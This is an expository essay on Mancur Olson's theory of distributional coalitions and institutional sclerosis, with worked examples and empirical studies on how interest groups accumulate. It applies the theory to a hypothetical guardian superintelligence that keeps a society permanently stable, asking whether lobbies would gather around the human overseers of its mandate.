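# Distributional coalitions in long-stable societies and under a guardian superintelligence

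## Olson's theory and the guardian scenario

Mancur Olson (1932–1998) was an American economist who studied why people with a common interest so often fail to act on it. His first major work, *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), dealt with single groups. *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982) used the same reasoning to explain why some countries' economies grow faster than others. Olson argued that a country that stays stable for a long time accumulates narrow interest groups such as trade associations, unions, professional bodies and cartels. Each group seeks a larger share of the national income, and together they make the economy less efficient and slower to change. Olson called this gradual loss of economic and political adaptability "institutional sclerosis". War or revolution sometimes destroys these groups, which he thought helped to explain the fast growth of Germany and Japan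 after 1945.

In Olson's theory, wars and revolutions sometimes clear away interest groups, so a permanently peaceful society would lose that check. Suppose an AI far more capable than humans protected civilization so well that no war or revolution ever came. Interest groups might then slowly accumulate and gather around the human institutions that oversee the AI. Whether they would depends on how well each step of Olson's argument holds up.

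### Shared benefits and free riding

Olson argued that people who share an interest will not necessarily act together to advance it. Many economists and political scientists before him had assumed that they would, much as one person looks after his own affairs. In *collective action*, his entry in the 2008 edition of *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics*, he gives the example of farmers who would all gain from a tariff on imports of their crop. If the tariff passes, every farmer gets the higher price, even those who gave nothing to the campaign. One farmer's dues will almost certainly not decide whether it passes. So a self-interested farmer keeps his money and hopes that the others pay, and the others can reason the same way.

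Economists call this free riding, which means enjoying a benefit that others provide without helping to provide it. The benefit is a collective good, or public good. Olson defined this as a good that nobody can feasibly keep from the rest of the group if anyone in the group consumes it.

Olson held that the problem arises even when everyone in a large group agrees on the goal and how to achieve it. His strongest evidence is the national state, which can draw on patriotism, ideology and a common culture, and which provides law and order that everyone needs. Yet he observed that no major state in modern history has supported itself through voluntary contributions instead of taxes.

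### A worked example

Suppose a new rule would be worth a total of $1 million to the firms in an industry, and the campaign to win it would cost $50,000. If the industry has 10 equal firms, each would gain $100,000, so one firm could pay for the whole campaign and still come out $50,000 ahead.

If the industry has 1,000 equal firms, each gains $1,000, so no firm will spend $50,000 on the campaign by itself. Split evenly, the campaign would cost each firm $50 for a gain of $1,000. But a firm that doesn't contribute still gains $1,000 if the others do, and its $50 is too little to fund the campaign if they don't.

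Olson put the condition in general form. Let V be the value of the collective good to the whole group, C its cost, and F the fraction of the group's gain that goes to one member. That member's gain is F × V, so the member profits from paying alone if F × V > C, or

F > C / V.

In the example, C / V is 0.05. A firm with a tenth share is above that threshold, and a firm with a thousandth share is far below it. If all firms have equal shares, each is above the threshold only when there are fewer than 20 firms.

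If one of the 1,000 firms is a giant that receives a tenth of the industry's gain, it has a reason to pay for lobbying on everyone's behalf. Olson described this as a tendency for the small to "exploit" the great. But the giant will pay for less lobbying than would be best for the industry. It gets ten cents of each extra dollar the industry gains, so it stops once another dollar of lobbying brings the industry less than ten dollars. Even groups that act therefore tend to get less of the collective good than would be best for them.

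Olson called a group "privileged" if at least one member would profit from paying alone, and "latent" if it is so large that nobody reacts when one member fails to contribute. An industry of 30 firms might be an intermediate group, in which no firm would pay alone but each can see what the others do. Firms in such a group might or might not end up paying. Even if each of the 10 firms has a reason to pay, all of them might hold back in the hope that another pays first. Olson mentioned this possibility only in a footnote because he doubted that such a standoff would last.

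Suppose the rule raises prices and costs 10 million consumers 20 cents each, for a total of $2 million, twice what the industry gains. If stopping the rule also cost $50,000, each consumer's share would be half a cent. But no consumer has a reason to spend more than 20 cents on the fight, and even reading about the rule takes more effort than that is worth. With nobody to oppose the 10 firms, the rule may well pass. If it does, society ends up $1 million poorer, before counting the cost of the campaign, even though everyone involved acted sensibly.

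Politicians have their own reasons to grant favors to organized groups. In his foreword to the Czech edition of the 1982 book, *Vzestup a pád národů* (2008), the economist Peter Boettke points out that an organized group repays a favor with immediate support, while the cost falls on people who are not organized. The same imbalance makes the favor hard to repeal. As long as the group stays strong, a politician who proposes repeal is certain to anger it and gains little support from others.

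### How large groups organize anyway

Large groups do exist, and some are very powerful. Olson explained them by selective incentives, which are rewards or penalties that depend on whether a person contributes to the group. Governments use compulsory taxes, and unions have used the closed shop, which makes membership a condition of employment.

Professional bodies use subtler methods. Olson described how the American Medical Association helped members defend themselves against malpractice suits and published journals they needed. In one survey of Michigan doctors, 89 percent received the Association's main journal. David Henderson's biography of Olson for Econlib describes how the Illinois Farm Bureau, which lobbied for farm subsidies, attracted members with cheap car insurance. People joined for the insurance, and the lobbying was a by-product.

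The same device would work for the industry of 1,000 firms. If a trade association sold each firm a useful service at a $50 profit, it could pay for the $50,000 campaign without relying on public spirit.

Some groups can use such devices more easily than others. The unemployed, for example, have no job that could require membership. Olson noted that no major country has a majority of its consumers in an organization that works mainly for consumers, and that most taxpayers and most of the poor also lack such organizations. Doctors and lawyers usually organize before manual workers, and skilled workers before unskilled ones. Selective incentives and small numbers both favor people who are already well placed. Olson cites an index of American lobbies from the late 1940s in which 825 of the 1,247 organizations represented business.

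Critics dispute the claim that small groups do better. The sociologist Pamela Oliver, writing on the paradox of group size, observes that Black Americans and women have produced much larger social movements in the United States than Armenian Americans or paraplegics have. Larger groups have more resources and more people who might contribute them. If a few people in every thousand will act out of conviction, a group of millions contains thousands of them, whatever the other members do. This is a good objection to the unqualified claim, but it does less to weaken the arithmetic above, which concerns the share of a benefit that each member receives. Olson's theory is strongest where the benefit is money, and he conceded that it was not particularly useful for studying religious and philanthropic organizations.

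### From groups to nations

The 1965 book is mostly about how groups come to supply themselves with things they would otherwise lack. Boettke describes the 1982 book as a study of the reverse, how groups that have learned to organize use their power to gain at the expense of others. Olson was also dissatisfied with how economists explained growth. They could measure how much came from new capital and how much from new technology, but this didn't explain why one society invests and invents more than another. He compared them to people who trace a river back to its streams and lakes without explaining the rain.

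Olson applies the same reasoning to organizations that he had earlier applied to individuals. A group that campaigned for policies to benefit the whole country would bear the full cost of the campaign, but its members would receive only a small share of the gain. *Explaining the rain*, Heckelman's review of 25 years of research on Olson's book, describes growth as another sort of public good, one that groups have little incentive to work for. They do better by seeking favors that others cannot share.

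Olson called such groups distributional coalitions. They are organized groups that seek a larger share of income, privilege or power for their members and bear little of the resulting loss to society. The opposite is an encompassing organization. Its members make up so much of society that they bear much of any loss it causes, which gives it some reason for restraint. Rosser, in *The rise and decline of Mancur Olson's view*, counts this distinction and the claim that coalitions accumulate over time as the two crucial additions to the earlier theory.

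Olson's list of what follows from all this has nine implications. In shortened form:

1. No country will organize all its common interests evenly, so bargaining among groups will not reach the best outcome for society.
2. Stable societies with unchanged borders tend to gather more collusion and more organized groups as time passes.
3. Members of small groups have disproportionate power to organize, and in stable societies this advantage shrinks without disappearing.
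4. On balance, special-interest groups lower efficiency and total income and make politics more divisive.
5. Encompassing organizations have some incentive to make society richer and to limit the damage when they redistribute income to their members.
6. Distributional coalitions decide more slowly than their individual members would, face crowded agendas, and fix prices more often than quantities.
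7. Distributional coalitions delay new technologies and the movement of resources to new uses, which lowers economic growth.
8. Once a coalition is large enough to succeed, it excludes newcomers and tries to limit the range of incomes and values among its members.
9. As coalitions accumulate, regulation grows more complex, government takes a larger role, and the direction of social evolution changes.

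Olson's second, fourth and seventh implications make up his main argument, and Heckelman reports that Olson gave them the most attention. Most later studies test the fourth and seventh or relate stability directly to growth. Only a handful directly test the second, that groups accumulate.

**Stable societies accumulate groups (2).** Groups take time to organize because they need leadership and luck. Olson tells how Jimmy Hoffa began his career as a union leader in an unorganized Detroit warehouse. When a load of strawberries arrived on a hot day, Hoffa persuaded his coworkers to strike, and the employer gave in to save the fruit. Most groups wait much longer for such an opportunity. But once a group has organized and found selective incentives, it can outlive its purpose. For example, an organization for drivers of horse teams took up the cause of truck drivers. If groups form slowly and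 hardly ever dissolve, their number rises as long as nothing violent happens. Olson allowed one exception in a parenthesis: groups need not accumulate where constitutional or legal limits leave them little scope.

**Groups reduce efficiency (4).** When a lobby wins a higher price or a lower tax for its industry, workers and capital move in until returns there match those elsewhere. The newcomers compete away most of the original members' gain, and they produce less of value than they did before they moved. If the members can keep newcomers out, they keep the gain, and the public gets less of the product at a higher price. Olson likened this fight over shares to wrestlers struggling over the contents of a china shop. It also embitters politics, because nobody can win unless somebody else loses.

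The qualifier "on balance" is needed because coalitions sometimes cancel one another out, as when a farmers' lobby wins the repeal of a tariff on farm machinery. In most of the socially useful cases Olson could find, one group was likewise resisting the damage done by another.

**Groups slow adaptation (7).** The seventh implication concerns how quickly an economy improves, whereas the fourth concerns how much it produces. *The Rise and Decline and Rise Again of Mancur Olson*, a 2021 post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, gives two reasons why groups slow adaptation: decisions are hard to reach when many groups must bargain over them, and many of those groups have an interest in the status quo.

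Delay can eventually reduce output much more than waste does. An economy that loses 5 percent of its output once, then grows as before, stays 5 percent behind. One whose growth falls from 2 percent a year to 1.5 percent is about 22 percent smaller after 50 years than it would have been, and 39 percent smaller after a century. If Olson's seventh implication is true, it is the alarming one for a society that expects to be stable for a very long time.

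### The guardian scenario

A guardian superintelligence is a hypothetical AI, far more capable than humans, that protects civilization and that no rival can challenge. It is useful here because it takes stability, the condition Olson emphasized, to its extreme. Conclusions about it are inferences from premises, and historical evidence can test them only indirectly, by testing the theory behind them.

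Four premises are stipulations:

- The guardian follows its mandate, meaning the goals, limits and exceptions that bind it. It does not deceive people or pursue aims of its own.
- It prevents war, revolution and catastrophe.
- It has no rival, human or artificial, that could defeat or replace it.
- Humans retain an oversight apparatus, meaning the people, offices and procedures that interpret, audit or amend the mandate.

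The first premise sets aside the very large problem of whether anyone could build such a system and have it do what they intended. Even a guardian that follows its mandate perfectly might serve some people better than others, if some people have more say over what the mandate means.

It is unclear whether that would happen. It is also unclear whether the guardian would prevent coalitions or break them up, which depends partly on whether its mandate requires it to. Slow adaptation might do little harm in a society with a far more capable protector to deal with its emergencies. The premises also leave open what people would still compete for. A guardian could make material goods abundant but leave status, land and authority as scarce as ever. People might also fight over the mandate for moral or religious reasons, and Olson's theory is weakest at explaining such conflicts.

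Preventing revolution means preventing the violent overthrow of a political order. An election, a court ruling or a reforming government could still strip a group of its privileges, unless the guardian's mandate protects those privileges, so the scenario leaves open how much peaceful change is possible.

Olson's second implication applies to stable societies with unchanged borders. The premises guarantee stability, but countries could still merge or divide by agreement. His exception could also apply, because a mandate could itself be the kind of legal limit that leaves organized groups little room to act.

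The arithmetic of the 10 firms also applies to the guardian scenario if money or effort can sway the overseers who interpret the mandate. The fourth premise makes these overseers human but doesn't specify how far others can influence them. Suppose some reading of the mandate would be worth $1 million to those firms, and persuading the overseers to adopt it would cost $50,000. Each firm would again have a reason to pay alone, and 10 million people who stood to lose 20 cents each would again have no reason to resist.

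## What makes a group a distributional coalition

Many groups want more for their members. A distributional coalition is one whose members bear little of the resulting loss, and a short formula shows how much difference that makes.

### The sL test

In the third chapter of the 1982 book, part of which *Readings #4 (part 1)* reproduces, Olson imagined an organization whose members have 1 percent of the country's income-earning capacity. His reasoning works for any share. Let s be the members' share of society's income, G the amount that a policy would win for them from everyone else, and L the resulting fall in society's total output. If everyone bears the lost output in proportion to income, the members bear s × L. They come out ahead if

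G > sL, or equivalently L < G / s.

| Members' share of income (s) | Loss to society at which members stop gaining, per dollar won |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | $1,000 |
| 1% | $100 |
| 10% | $10 |
| 50% | $2 |

Suppose a group with 1 percent of income wins $10 million through a policy that costs the country $600 million in output. Its members bear $6 million of that loss, so they come out $4 million ahead. Everyone else is $604 million worse off. A group with half the country's income would bear $300 million of the loss to win the same $10 million, so it would reject the policy.

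The same fraction determines whether a group will do something useful for the country, since its members receive only s of the benefit. If s is 1 percent, a campaign for a better tax system pays off for the members only if each dollar they spend makes the country at least $100 richer, while at 50 percent the country has to gain only $2 per dollar spent.

The test gives the loss that a group would be willing to cause, which may be far more than the loss its policies cause. Research begun by the economist Arnold Harberger found that monopoly costs only a small part of national income. Olson acknowledged this research but thought the losses could sometimes be colossal. The test can't settle that dispute, but it shows that a narrow group's self-interest puts almost no limit on the damage.

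It also assumes that members can't avoid their share of the loss. If their subsidy is funded by a tax they don't pay, they bear even less than s.

Olson applied the term to both lobbies and cartels. He used "cartel" for any group that colludes in a market, including unions and professional associations. Neither a lobby nor a cartel needs a majority. A cartel needs control over supply in one market, and a lobby needs enough money or campaign workers to matter to a few politicians.

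### Encompassing organizations

The formula has no cutoff between narrow coalitions and encompassing organizations, because the part of the loss that members bear rises gradually with s. Olson compared the members of a highly encompassing organization to partners in a firm with only a few partners.

The share is the group's share of income, which need not match its share of the population. Gustafsson (1986), in *Rise and Decline of Nations*, an article on Sweden, took Olson to be counting members. Olson (1986), in *An Appreciation of the Tests and Criticisms*, replied that his logic would not allow this, since ten very large firms could be more encompassing than a union with 50,000 members.

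Olson expected encompassing organizations to reject the most wasteful policies and, when they did redistribute, to look for the least wasteful way. His example is a car industry so profitable that it could pay 50 percent more than other industries for the same skills. At that wage, car makers hire fewer people, and workers who would produce more in car plants stay in less productive jobs. A union of car workers would still demand the high wage, but a union of all workers would hold it down, because its members as a whole earn most when each works where he produces most.

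Even so, an organization with half of all income can gain from doing harm. If it takes $10 million from the other half of society and this reduces society's output by $15 million, its members bear $7.5 million of the loss and still gain $2.5 million. In Resources' *why both the right and the left have failed*, an article based on the 1982 book, Olson wrote only that more encompassing groups might improve matters "a little".

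Most countries also have more than one large organization, and Rasch and Sørensen (1986) point out in *Organizational Behavior and Economic Growth* that these can free-ride on one another. Each would rather show restraint alone than see all of them grab for a larger share, but if enough others show restraint, it may do best by grabbing. Game theorists call this situation Chicken, and its outcome is hard to predict. Rasch and Sørensen also built a small mathematical model in which a larger organization puts more effort into both growth and enlarging its own share. When they fixed the organization's total resources, the model no longer determined which effort would rise.

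### A national union federation

The LO, Sweden's main trade union federation, is a good test of Olson's theory. By Gustafsson's figures, it had 2.16 million members in 1983, in a workforce of about 4.2 million. From the 1950s it coordinated wage demands across industries, as he would expect of an encompassing union. But it also favored government bailouts of Swedish shipyards, which Olson thought were bad for Swedish workers as a whole.

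An invented example shows how both could happen. Suppose shipyard workers have 1 percent of national income and the federation, which includes them, has 50 percent. Taxpayers give the shipyard workers $10 million, and the country loses another $15 million in output because they stay in unproductive jobs. The shipyard workers bear 1 percent of the tax and 1 percent of the lost output, so they gain $9.75 million overall. The federation's members bear half of each, so together they lose $2.5 million overall. For the federation, G in the test is only $5 million, because its own members pay half the subsidy, and sL is $7.5 million.

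The federation should therefore oppose the bailout. Its leaders may support it anyway, because they need the branches' votes to win office and a branch can ask for a favor in return. Olson added that a small group of members with selective incentives of its own can organize a lobby inside the federation. He doubted that any law could stop this without abolishing the freedom to organize. His evidence on the shipyards was thin, though. It came from a conversation with the economist Assar Lindbeck, and Olson only presumed that the shipyard unions were behind the LO's position.

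Leaders can also have interests of their own. Olson noted in Resources that officers rarely want to close an association that gives them jobs and power. A handful of officers has a share of national income close to zero, so if they answer to nobody, a federation of millions could behave like the narrowest lobby. We should therefore measure s as the income share of the people whose support the leaders need, which may be much smaller than that of the whole membership.

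Olson thought large political parties were more stable in winner-take-all elections. Car makers, for example, can't win a presidency with a party of their own, so they have to stay in a broad one, and every wing of that party suffers if the party loses. Gustafsson likewise gave Sweden's political parties more credit than its unions for policies that served the whole country.

Gustafsson also argued that the dates don't fit Olson's explanation. Sweden grew fast for much of the century before 1970, but the LO gained enough authority to make encompassing policy only around the Second World War. After 1970 Swedish unions covered even more of the workforce, yet growth fell from about 3.8 percent a year to about 1.5 percent. The earlier period is the more serious problem for Olson, since growth slowed after 1970 in practically all of the 18 countries he had studied.

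### Oligarchies, classes, bureaucracies and captured agencies

Oligarchy is rule by a few people, but Olson's problem can arise where nobody rules, because many competing groups can each win a favor that costs the others more than the group gains. Rasch and Sørensen describe a set of projects that each benefit one group at the expense of the rest. Each project loses if everyone votes on them one at a time, but they can all pass if the groups trade votes or if small committees of the groups that benefit make the decisions.

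An oligarchy might even do less of this kind of damage, because a few families with half the country's income would bear half of any loss. Olson (1993), in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, argued that a secure autocrat has an encompassing interest for much the same reason. A guardian could therefore prevent every coup without reducing the problem of distributional coalitions.

A social class has common interests but usually no organization. McLean (1998), in *Good government*, notes that the poor outnumber the rich in every democracy, so they could vote themselves much more of the national income. But most of them free ride instead of campaigning for it. Usually only part of a class organizes, sometimes at the expense of the rest, as when car workers win a wage that keeps other workers out of car plants.

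A bureaucracy is a hierarchy of officials who administer rules. It can be slow and wasteful even if no one in it is seeking a larger share for themselves. But its staff can organize, and their union could be a distributional coalition even though the bureaucracy itself is not. In Sweden, public employees gained the right to strike in 1965, and by 1979 the local government workers' union had become the largest in LO, a national confederation of trade unions.

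A coalition may capture a public agency, which means steering it towards the coalition's own interests. The coalition is the group that does this, not the agency it captures. Unger and van Waarden (1999), in *Interest associations and economic growth*, report that American agencies that regulated one industry, such as the Interstate Commerce Commission, were rather prone to capture because they usually faced one dominant organization. Agencies that dealt with many industries, such as the Environmental Protection Agency, could play opposing interests off against each other and kept more independence.

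This counts against any simple rule that more groups mean more harm. But a coalition can do well without capturing an agency. It can persuade a legislature, or fix prices with no help from government.

### A licensing board, a consumer association and a standards body

A medical licensing board is a public body, so the possible coalition is the profession it licenses. Suppose doctors receive 1 percent of national income and the board adds a year to required training. If the extra year prevents enough mistakes, society gains. If it mainly keeps newcomers out, fees rise, and by the sL test doctors would gain from the rule even if it cost society 99 times what they won.

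The people the rule kept out could do little about it. Olson observed in his dictionary entry that people who would profit from entering a closed profession almost never have selective incentives to help them organize. Doctors would defend the rule as a safety measure in both cases, perhaps sincerely. To tell the cases apart, someone would have to check whether patients did better and whether the board was turning away competent applicants.

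A consumer association has the opposite difficulty, because nearly everyone can free-ride on its work. McLean wrote that about 1 million British consumers belonged to the Consumers' Association and 45 million did not. Most members joined for its magazine, *Which?*, and even that was free to read in public libraries. The association had spent 40 years lobbying against practices that made cars up to 25 percent more expensive in Britain than on the continent.

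In that campaign the association was not a distributional coalition, because cheaper cars would have helped millions of people who had never paid it anything. But an organization can't be classified by its name. If the same association won a price cap that gave its members cheap goods and left other people with shortages, it would be acting as a distributional coalition.

The third case is a body that sets quality or safety standards. Around 1900 Dutch butter makers mixed so much margarine into their butter that foreigners called the mixture "Dutch butter". Unger and van Waarden report that exports fell to a record low. No firm could repair the country's reputation alone, so firms formed associations that set quality standards, took control of the butter auctions and boycotted dishonest merchants. Later the state required an official mark on exported butter and cheese and left the associations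 to run the scheme.

This work was productive because buyers could trust the butter again and honest producers could sell it. But a group that can boycott dishonest merchants can also boycott merchants who charge less, and its standards can exclude safe new products as easily as adulterated ones.

### When the same group does both

Unger and van Waarden think Olson's picture is one-sided. In a study they draw on, 47 percent of 352 business associations in nine countries ran vocational training and 35 percent had joint research programs. A firm that trains workers may lose them to a competitor that trains nobody, so firms left to themselves train too few. An association can divide the cost of training among its members. Dutch associations of travel agencies and builders also ran funds that protected customers if a firm went bankrupt, and others set up arbitration boards that settled disputes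 more cheaply than courts.

Unger and van Waarden's boldest example is a Dutch building cartel. Its members met before submitting bids and could agree to compare prices, give the cheapest bidder the right to the job, and add surcharges to the bid. The European Commission took action against the cartel, and the European Court of Justice condemned it. Yet among the 12 countries in their comparison, only Portugal and Greece had lower building prices than the Netherlands. That is surprising if the cartel was simply overcharging its customers, but it is weak evidence that the cartel helped them, because building costs differ between countries for many reasons and nobody knows what Dutch prices would have been without it.

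Olson accepted that some organizations make their members more efficient, or win public goods that mainly benefit their members and are worth more than they cost. But he thought such cases were uncommon, and called special-interest organizations "overwhelmingly oriented to struggles over the distribution of income and wealth". The survey of associations makes "overwhelmingly" hard to accept for European business, though it doesn't show that the useful work outweighs the harm, since the same association can run training programs and lobby for tariffs.

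One rule can serve both purposes. In Germany, chambers with compulsory membership set training standards and have a monopoly on the exams. People must take the courses before they can open certain kinds of business. The system has given German industry highly skilled workers, but it also lets established firms decide how hard it is to become their competitor.

Rasch and Sørensen treat "distributional" as a strategy that a group may or may not choose. They argue that government committees in Norway usually act only on unanimous or compromise proposals, so even a small group has to offer something to the others. This reading fits the evidence better than a fixed list of bad organizations. But if a group counts as distributional only once it has done harm, the claim that distributional coalitions do harm is true by definition. A fair test has to identify the groups in advance, for example by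 their share of income and their control over entry or prices.

A group's strategy can also change over time. Friedrich (2011), in *Policy Persistence and Rent Extraction*, suggests that many lobbies start by promoting something useful and keep promoting it after it stops being useful. When the US government introduced farm subsidies during the depression of the 1930s, the agriculture secretary called them a temporary response to an emergency. About 70 years later, American farmers still received prices 15 percent above world levels. In Friedrich's model, voters may even be right to re-elect politicians who keep such programs going too long, because groups with good long-term projects have high costs at the start and would not come forward if they expected to lose support early.

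## Whether groups keep accumulating in a stable society

Olson's claim that stable societies accumulate groups depends on how fast groups form and how often they disappear. He thought they form slowly and almost never disappear. If he was right, the number of groups in a stable society has no upper limit. But if even a small share of groups disappears each year, the number eventually stops rising, and a society stable for 1,000 years may have hardly more groups than one stable for 150.

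### Why Olson expected groups to build up

Olson uses historical examples to show that groups form slowly. In the chapter reproduced in *Readings #4 (part 1)*, he dates the first lasting modern trade union, Britain's Amalgamated Society of Engineers, to 1851, nearly a century after the Industrial Revolution began. American union membership grew fastest between 1937 and 1945, long after the country had industrialized. American farmers had common interests from the founding of the republic but no large, stable organization until a government-funded agency organized the Farm Bureau after the First World War.

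Small and large groups are slow to organize for different reasons. In a small group, each member may hold out for a lower share of the cost, sometimes indefinitely. A large group needs selective incentives, and somebody has to invent them. If the group plans to pay for lobbying with profits from a business such as insurance, the business may fail, or the person who makes it succeed may prefer to keep the profits.

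Olson argues that groups last because their leaders want to keep their jobs, an idea that goes back to the sociologist Max Weber. But Olson's evidence that groups last is weaker than his evidence that they are slow to form. Surviving organizations are easier to remember than ones that closed, so measuring how often groups close requires counting both.

### Two paths over 1,000 years

Suppose 20 new groups form every year, starting from none. If no group ever closes, there are 20 × t groups after t years. If 2 percent of existing groups close each year, closures increase along with the number of groups until they cancel out the 20 new ones. That happens at 1,000 groups, because 2 percent of 1,000 is 20. The number of groups after t years is then

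N = 1,000 × (1 − 0.98^t).

| Years of stability | No group closes | 0.1% close each year | 2% close each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 | 976 | 636 |
| 150 | 3,000 | 2,787 | 952 |
| 1,000 | 20,000 | 12,646 | 1,000 |

If 2 percent of groups close each year, the number of groups reaches about 95 percent of its ceiling after 150 years, and the next 850 years add only 48, compared with 17,000 if none close.

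The middle column shows why it matters over a long period whether groups close rarely or never. If 0.1 percent of groups close each year, the average group lasts 1,000 years. A historian with 150 years of imperfect records could hardly distinguish that rate from zero, yet after 1,000 years there would be over a third fewer groups than if none had closed. Even a good record of the past two centuries might therefore be a poor guide to a civilization that a guardian had kept stable for millennia.

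### Crowding

In the 2 percent example, groups don't affect one another, and ordinary closures are enough to stop the growth. But groups may also compete. In *The Population Ecology of Interest Representation*, a 1996 book about lobbying in the 50 American states, the political scientists Virginia Gray and David Lowery argued that the number of groups depends mainly on their environment. Ecologists call the number of animals that a habitat can support its "carrying capacity". For interest groups, carrying capacity is the number that the available members, money and political attention can sustain.

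Suppose a state has one hospital association. The children's hospitals might form their own, and then the rural hospitals might do the same. Each new association represents fewer hospitals, collects less in dues and has less new information to give legislators. Eventually it isn't worth founding another, and some of the existing associations close or merge.

*The Construction of Interest Communities*, by Lowery, Gray and Monogan, compares Olson's theory with Gray and Lowery's energy-stability-area model. "Area" is the number of people or institutions a group could represent. "Energy" covers the issues before the government and the uncertainty of their outcome, both of which give people reasons to lobby. "Stability" refers to profound upheavals, such as a devastating war, after which much of the interest-group system has to start again. That idea came from Olson, who thought rebuilding takes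 a century or so. Gray and Lowery found that groups reach their carrying capacity far more quickly, so the stability term has no practical importance in a stable democracy.

Suppose the example also includes crowding, with every 100 existing groups discouraging one new group a year. The number of groups then levels off at about 667, when 13 form and 13 close each year. It also levels off sooner, reaching 78 percent of its ceiling after 50 years, compared with 64 percent without crowding.

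Studies that follow groups over time mostly support this picture. Lowery and colleagues rely most on research into American gay and lesbian rights organizations since about 1950. At first, few organizations formed and many closed. As such groups became accepted, many formed and few closed. Closures eventually caught up, and growth nearly stopped. The total number of organizations therefore followed an S-shaped curve, whereas Lowery and colleagues think Olson's theory implies a straight line. *Continuing the Collective Action Dilemma*, a study of national voluntary associations in the United States from 1974 to 1999, also found that survival depended on how crowded the field was. Associations survived longer if they had more resources or if their issues got more government attention.

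The pattern doesn't appear everywhere. *The population ecology of interest groups and counter-mobilization* (Hightower, 2024) examines 103 American reproductive-rights organizations founded between 1920 and 1985. New abortion-rights groups formed faster as their number grew, up to a point, and then more slowly, which is consistent with crowding. The number of anti-abortion groups had no significant effect on how fast new ones formed. They seemed to form in response to the growth of abortion-rights groups, though the statistical evidence for this was weak. The data came from a directory published in 1987, which probably missed some groups that had already closed. Still, the result suggests that one group can give others a reason to organize against it, so crowding isn't the only way groups affect one another.

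Researchers also disagree about whether crowding keeps new groups out or pushes existing groups out. Gray and Lowery (2001), in *The expression of density dependence in state communities of organized interests*, examined this with better data and got sharply different results from their earlier ones. The answer matters for Olson's theory. If crowding mainly deters newcomers, a long peace protects the groups that organized first. If it mainly pushes groups out, new groups can still replace old ones in a society that is full of groups.

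### Counts of associations and unions

Unger and van Waarden tested Olson's claim against counts that go back more than a century. They used van Waarden's file of 1,664 national trade associations founded in the Netherlands between 1880 and 1960, which he had compiled from directories of the time. They compared it with other researchers' counts of trade associations in Canada and the United States, and of trade unions in Sweden, the Netherlands and Britain.

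In the United States, 70 trade associations formed in 1900–04 and 229 in 1945–49. After that, between 210 and 279 formed in every five-year period up to 1979. Closures caught up with foundings, and the total stabilized. One estimate puts the saturation point at about 1,400 associations. If the total stays near 1,400 while about 48 new associations form each year, between 3 and 4 percent must close or merge each year. This rough calculation suggests that the 2 percent in the example is not too high.

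The number of unions fell. Unger and van Waarden give these figures:

| Country | Year with most unions | Unions in 1985, as share of that peak | Average members per union, 1892–1900 | Average members per union, 1980–85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 1920 | 24.7% | 1,341 | 26,887 |
| Sweden | 1931 | 37.4% | 604 | 46,143 |
| Netherlands | 1932 | 68.4% | 309 | 6,169 |

Sweden is an awkward case for Olson because it stayed at peace throughout the period and still lost more than 60 percent of its unions. But most of these unions continued as parts of larger ones. Only 25 Swedish unions dissolved between 1892 and 1985, while more than 360 disappeared through mergers. This fits Olson's view that established organizations rarely die.

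Britain fits it much less well. More than 1,800 British unions dissolved over the same period, and a similar number disappeared in mergers. Olson could reply that many of these were young and weak, and that he expected only groups with selective incentives to last. New organizations do fail more often than old ones. But the counts don't show which unions had selective incentives, and it would be circular to assume that the survivors had them and the others didn't.

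Olson also had more groups in mind than trade associations and unions. His second implication covers "collusions" as well as organizations, and firms that secretly fix prices don't appear in a directory. Professional bodies and citizens' groups could multiply while unions merge. The counts are good evidence against a steady rise in every kind of group, but they can't show that the total number of distributional coalitions stopped growing.

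### Comparisons between states and countries

Another way to test the claim is to compare places that have been stable for different lengths of time. Heckelman reports that Olson did this with the American states, counting each state's age from statehood, or from the end of the Civil War if it had belonged to the Confederacy, and found that older states had higher union membership. This is weak support because membership measures how many people belong to unions, not how many groups exist, and the Swedish figures show that these are different. Older states may also have had more union members because they industrialized earlier.

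Bischoff (2003), in *Determinants of the Increase in the Number of Interest Groups*, raised a similar objection about countries. Economic development could produce much the same rise in the number of groups over time as stability would, because a developed economy has more industries and professions, and each can form its own association. Bischoff compared 21 members of the OECD, an organization of mostly rich democracies. He found that economic development had a significant positive effect, while how long a country had been politically stable had no significant effect. With so few countries, though, the study could have missed a real effect of stability.

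Wilson, Coates and Heckelman's *Determinants of Interest Group Formation* (2007) is more favorable to Olson. Using panel data, which follow the same countries over time, it found that stability contributes to the formation of groups, along with socioeconomic development, the political system, and a country's size and diversity. This is the best direct evidence for Olson's second implication, but it doesn't show that the number of groups rises forever.

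These two studies may conflict less than they seem to. In the 2 percent example, a country that goes from 10 to 50 years of stability gains 453 groups, while one that goes from 150 to 190 years gains 26. A comparison of mostly long-stable countries could therefore miss an effect that is large in younger political systems. It is uncertain whether this explains the disagreement, since the studies also differ in method.

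### Why the same data can support both theories

Many researchers have tested Olson's account of free riding by comparing how much different industries or states lobby at a single date. Lowery and colleagues argue that these tests can't easily distinguish his theory from the population ecology model, even though the two imply very different things about how many groups a society ends up with.

Tests of Olson's theory typically measure the share of potential lobbies that actually lobby, which should fall as the number of potential lobbies rises, because free riding gets easier. Tests of the ecology model typically measure the number that lobby, which should rise with the number of potential lobbies, but more and more slowly because of crowding.

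Suppose three states have 20, 100 and 300 insurance companies, of which 8, 16 and 24 lobby. The number that lobby rises more slowly than the number of companies, as the ecology model predicts. The share that lobby falls from 40 percent to 16 percent to 8 percent, as Olson's theory predicts. But the share is the number that lobby divided by the number of companies, so both predictions hold whenever lobbying grows less than in proportion to the number of companies.

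Lowery and colleagues put the condition slightly differently, writing that Olson's theory will pass the test whenever each additional company adds more than zero and less than one lobby. That isn't quite enough, because if one company in ten lobbied in every state, each additional company would add a tenth of a lobby, but the share would stay at 10 percent and free riding would not seem to increase. Their main point still holds, because the ecology model also predicts that lobbying will grow less than in proportion to the number of companies.

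They demonstrated the problem with 5,658 health organizations that registered to lobby in the American states in 1997. They measured the size of the health finance sector by its number of insurance establishments. About half of potential lobbies registered in states with fewer than about 20 establishments, but under 10 percent did in states with more than 150. Over the same range, the number of registrations rose from under 10 to 20 or more. Researchers would credit free riding if they looked only at the share that registered, and crowding if they looked only at the number.

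Lowery and colleagues still prefer the ecology model, partly because more health organizations registered in states with more health bills and closer party competition. They say these factors should not matter if free riding drives lobbying. But they could matter under Olson's own condition for one member to pay alone, F > C / V. A bill that could cost an industry a lot of money raises V, the value of successful lobbying, so more firms would find lobbying worth paying for.

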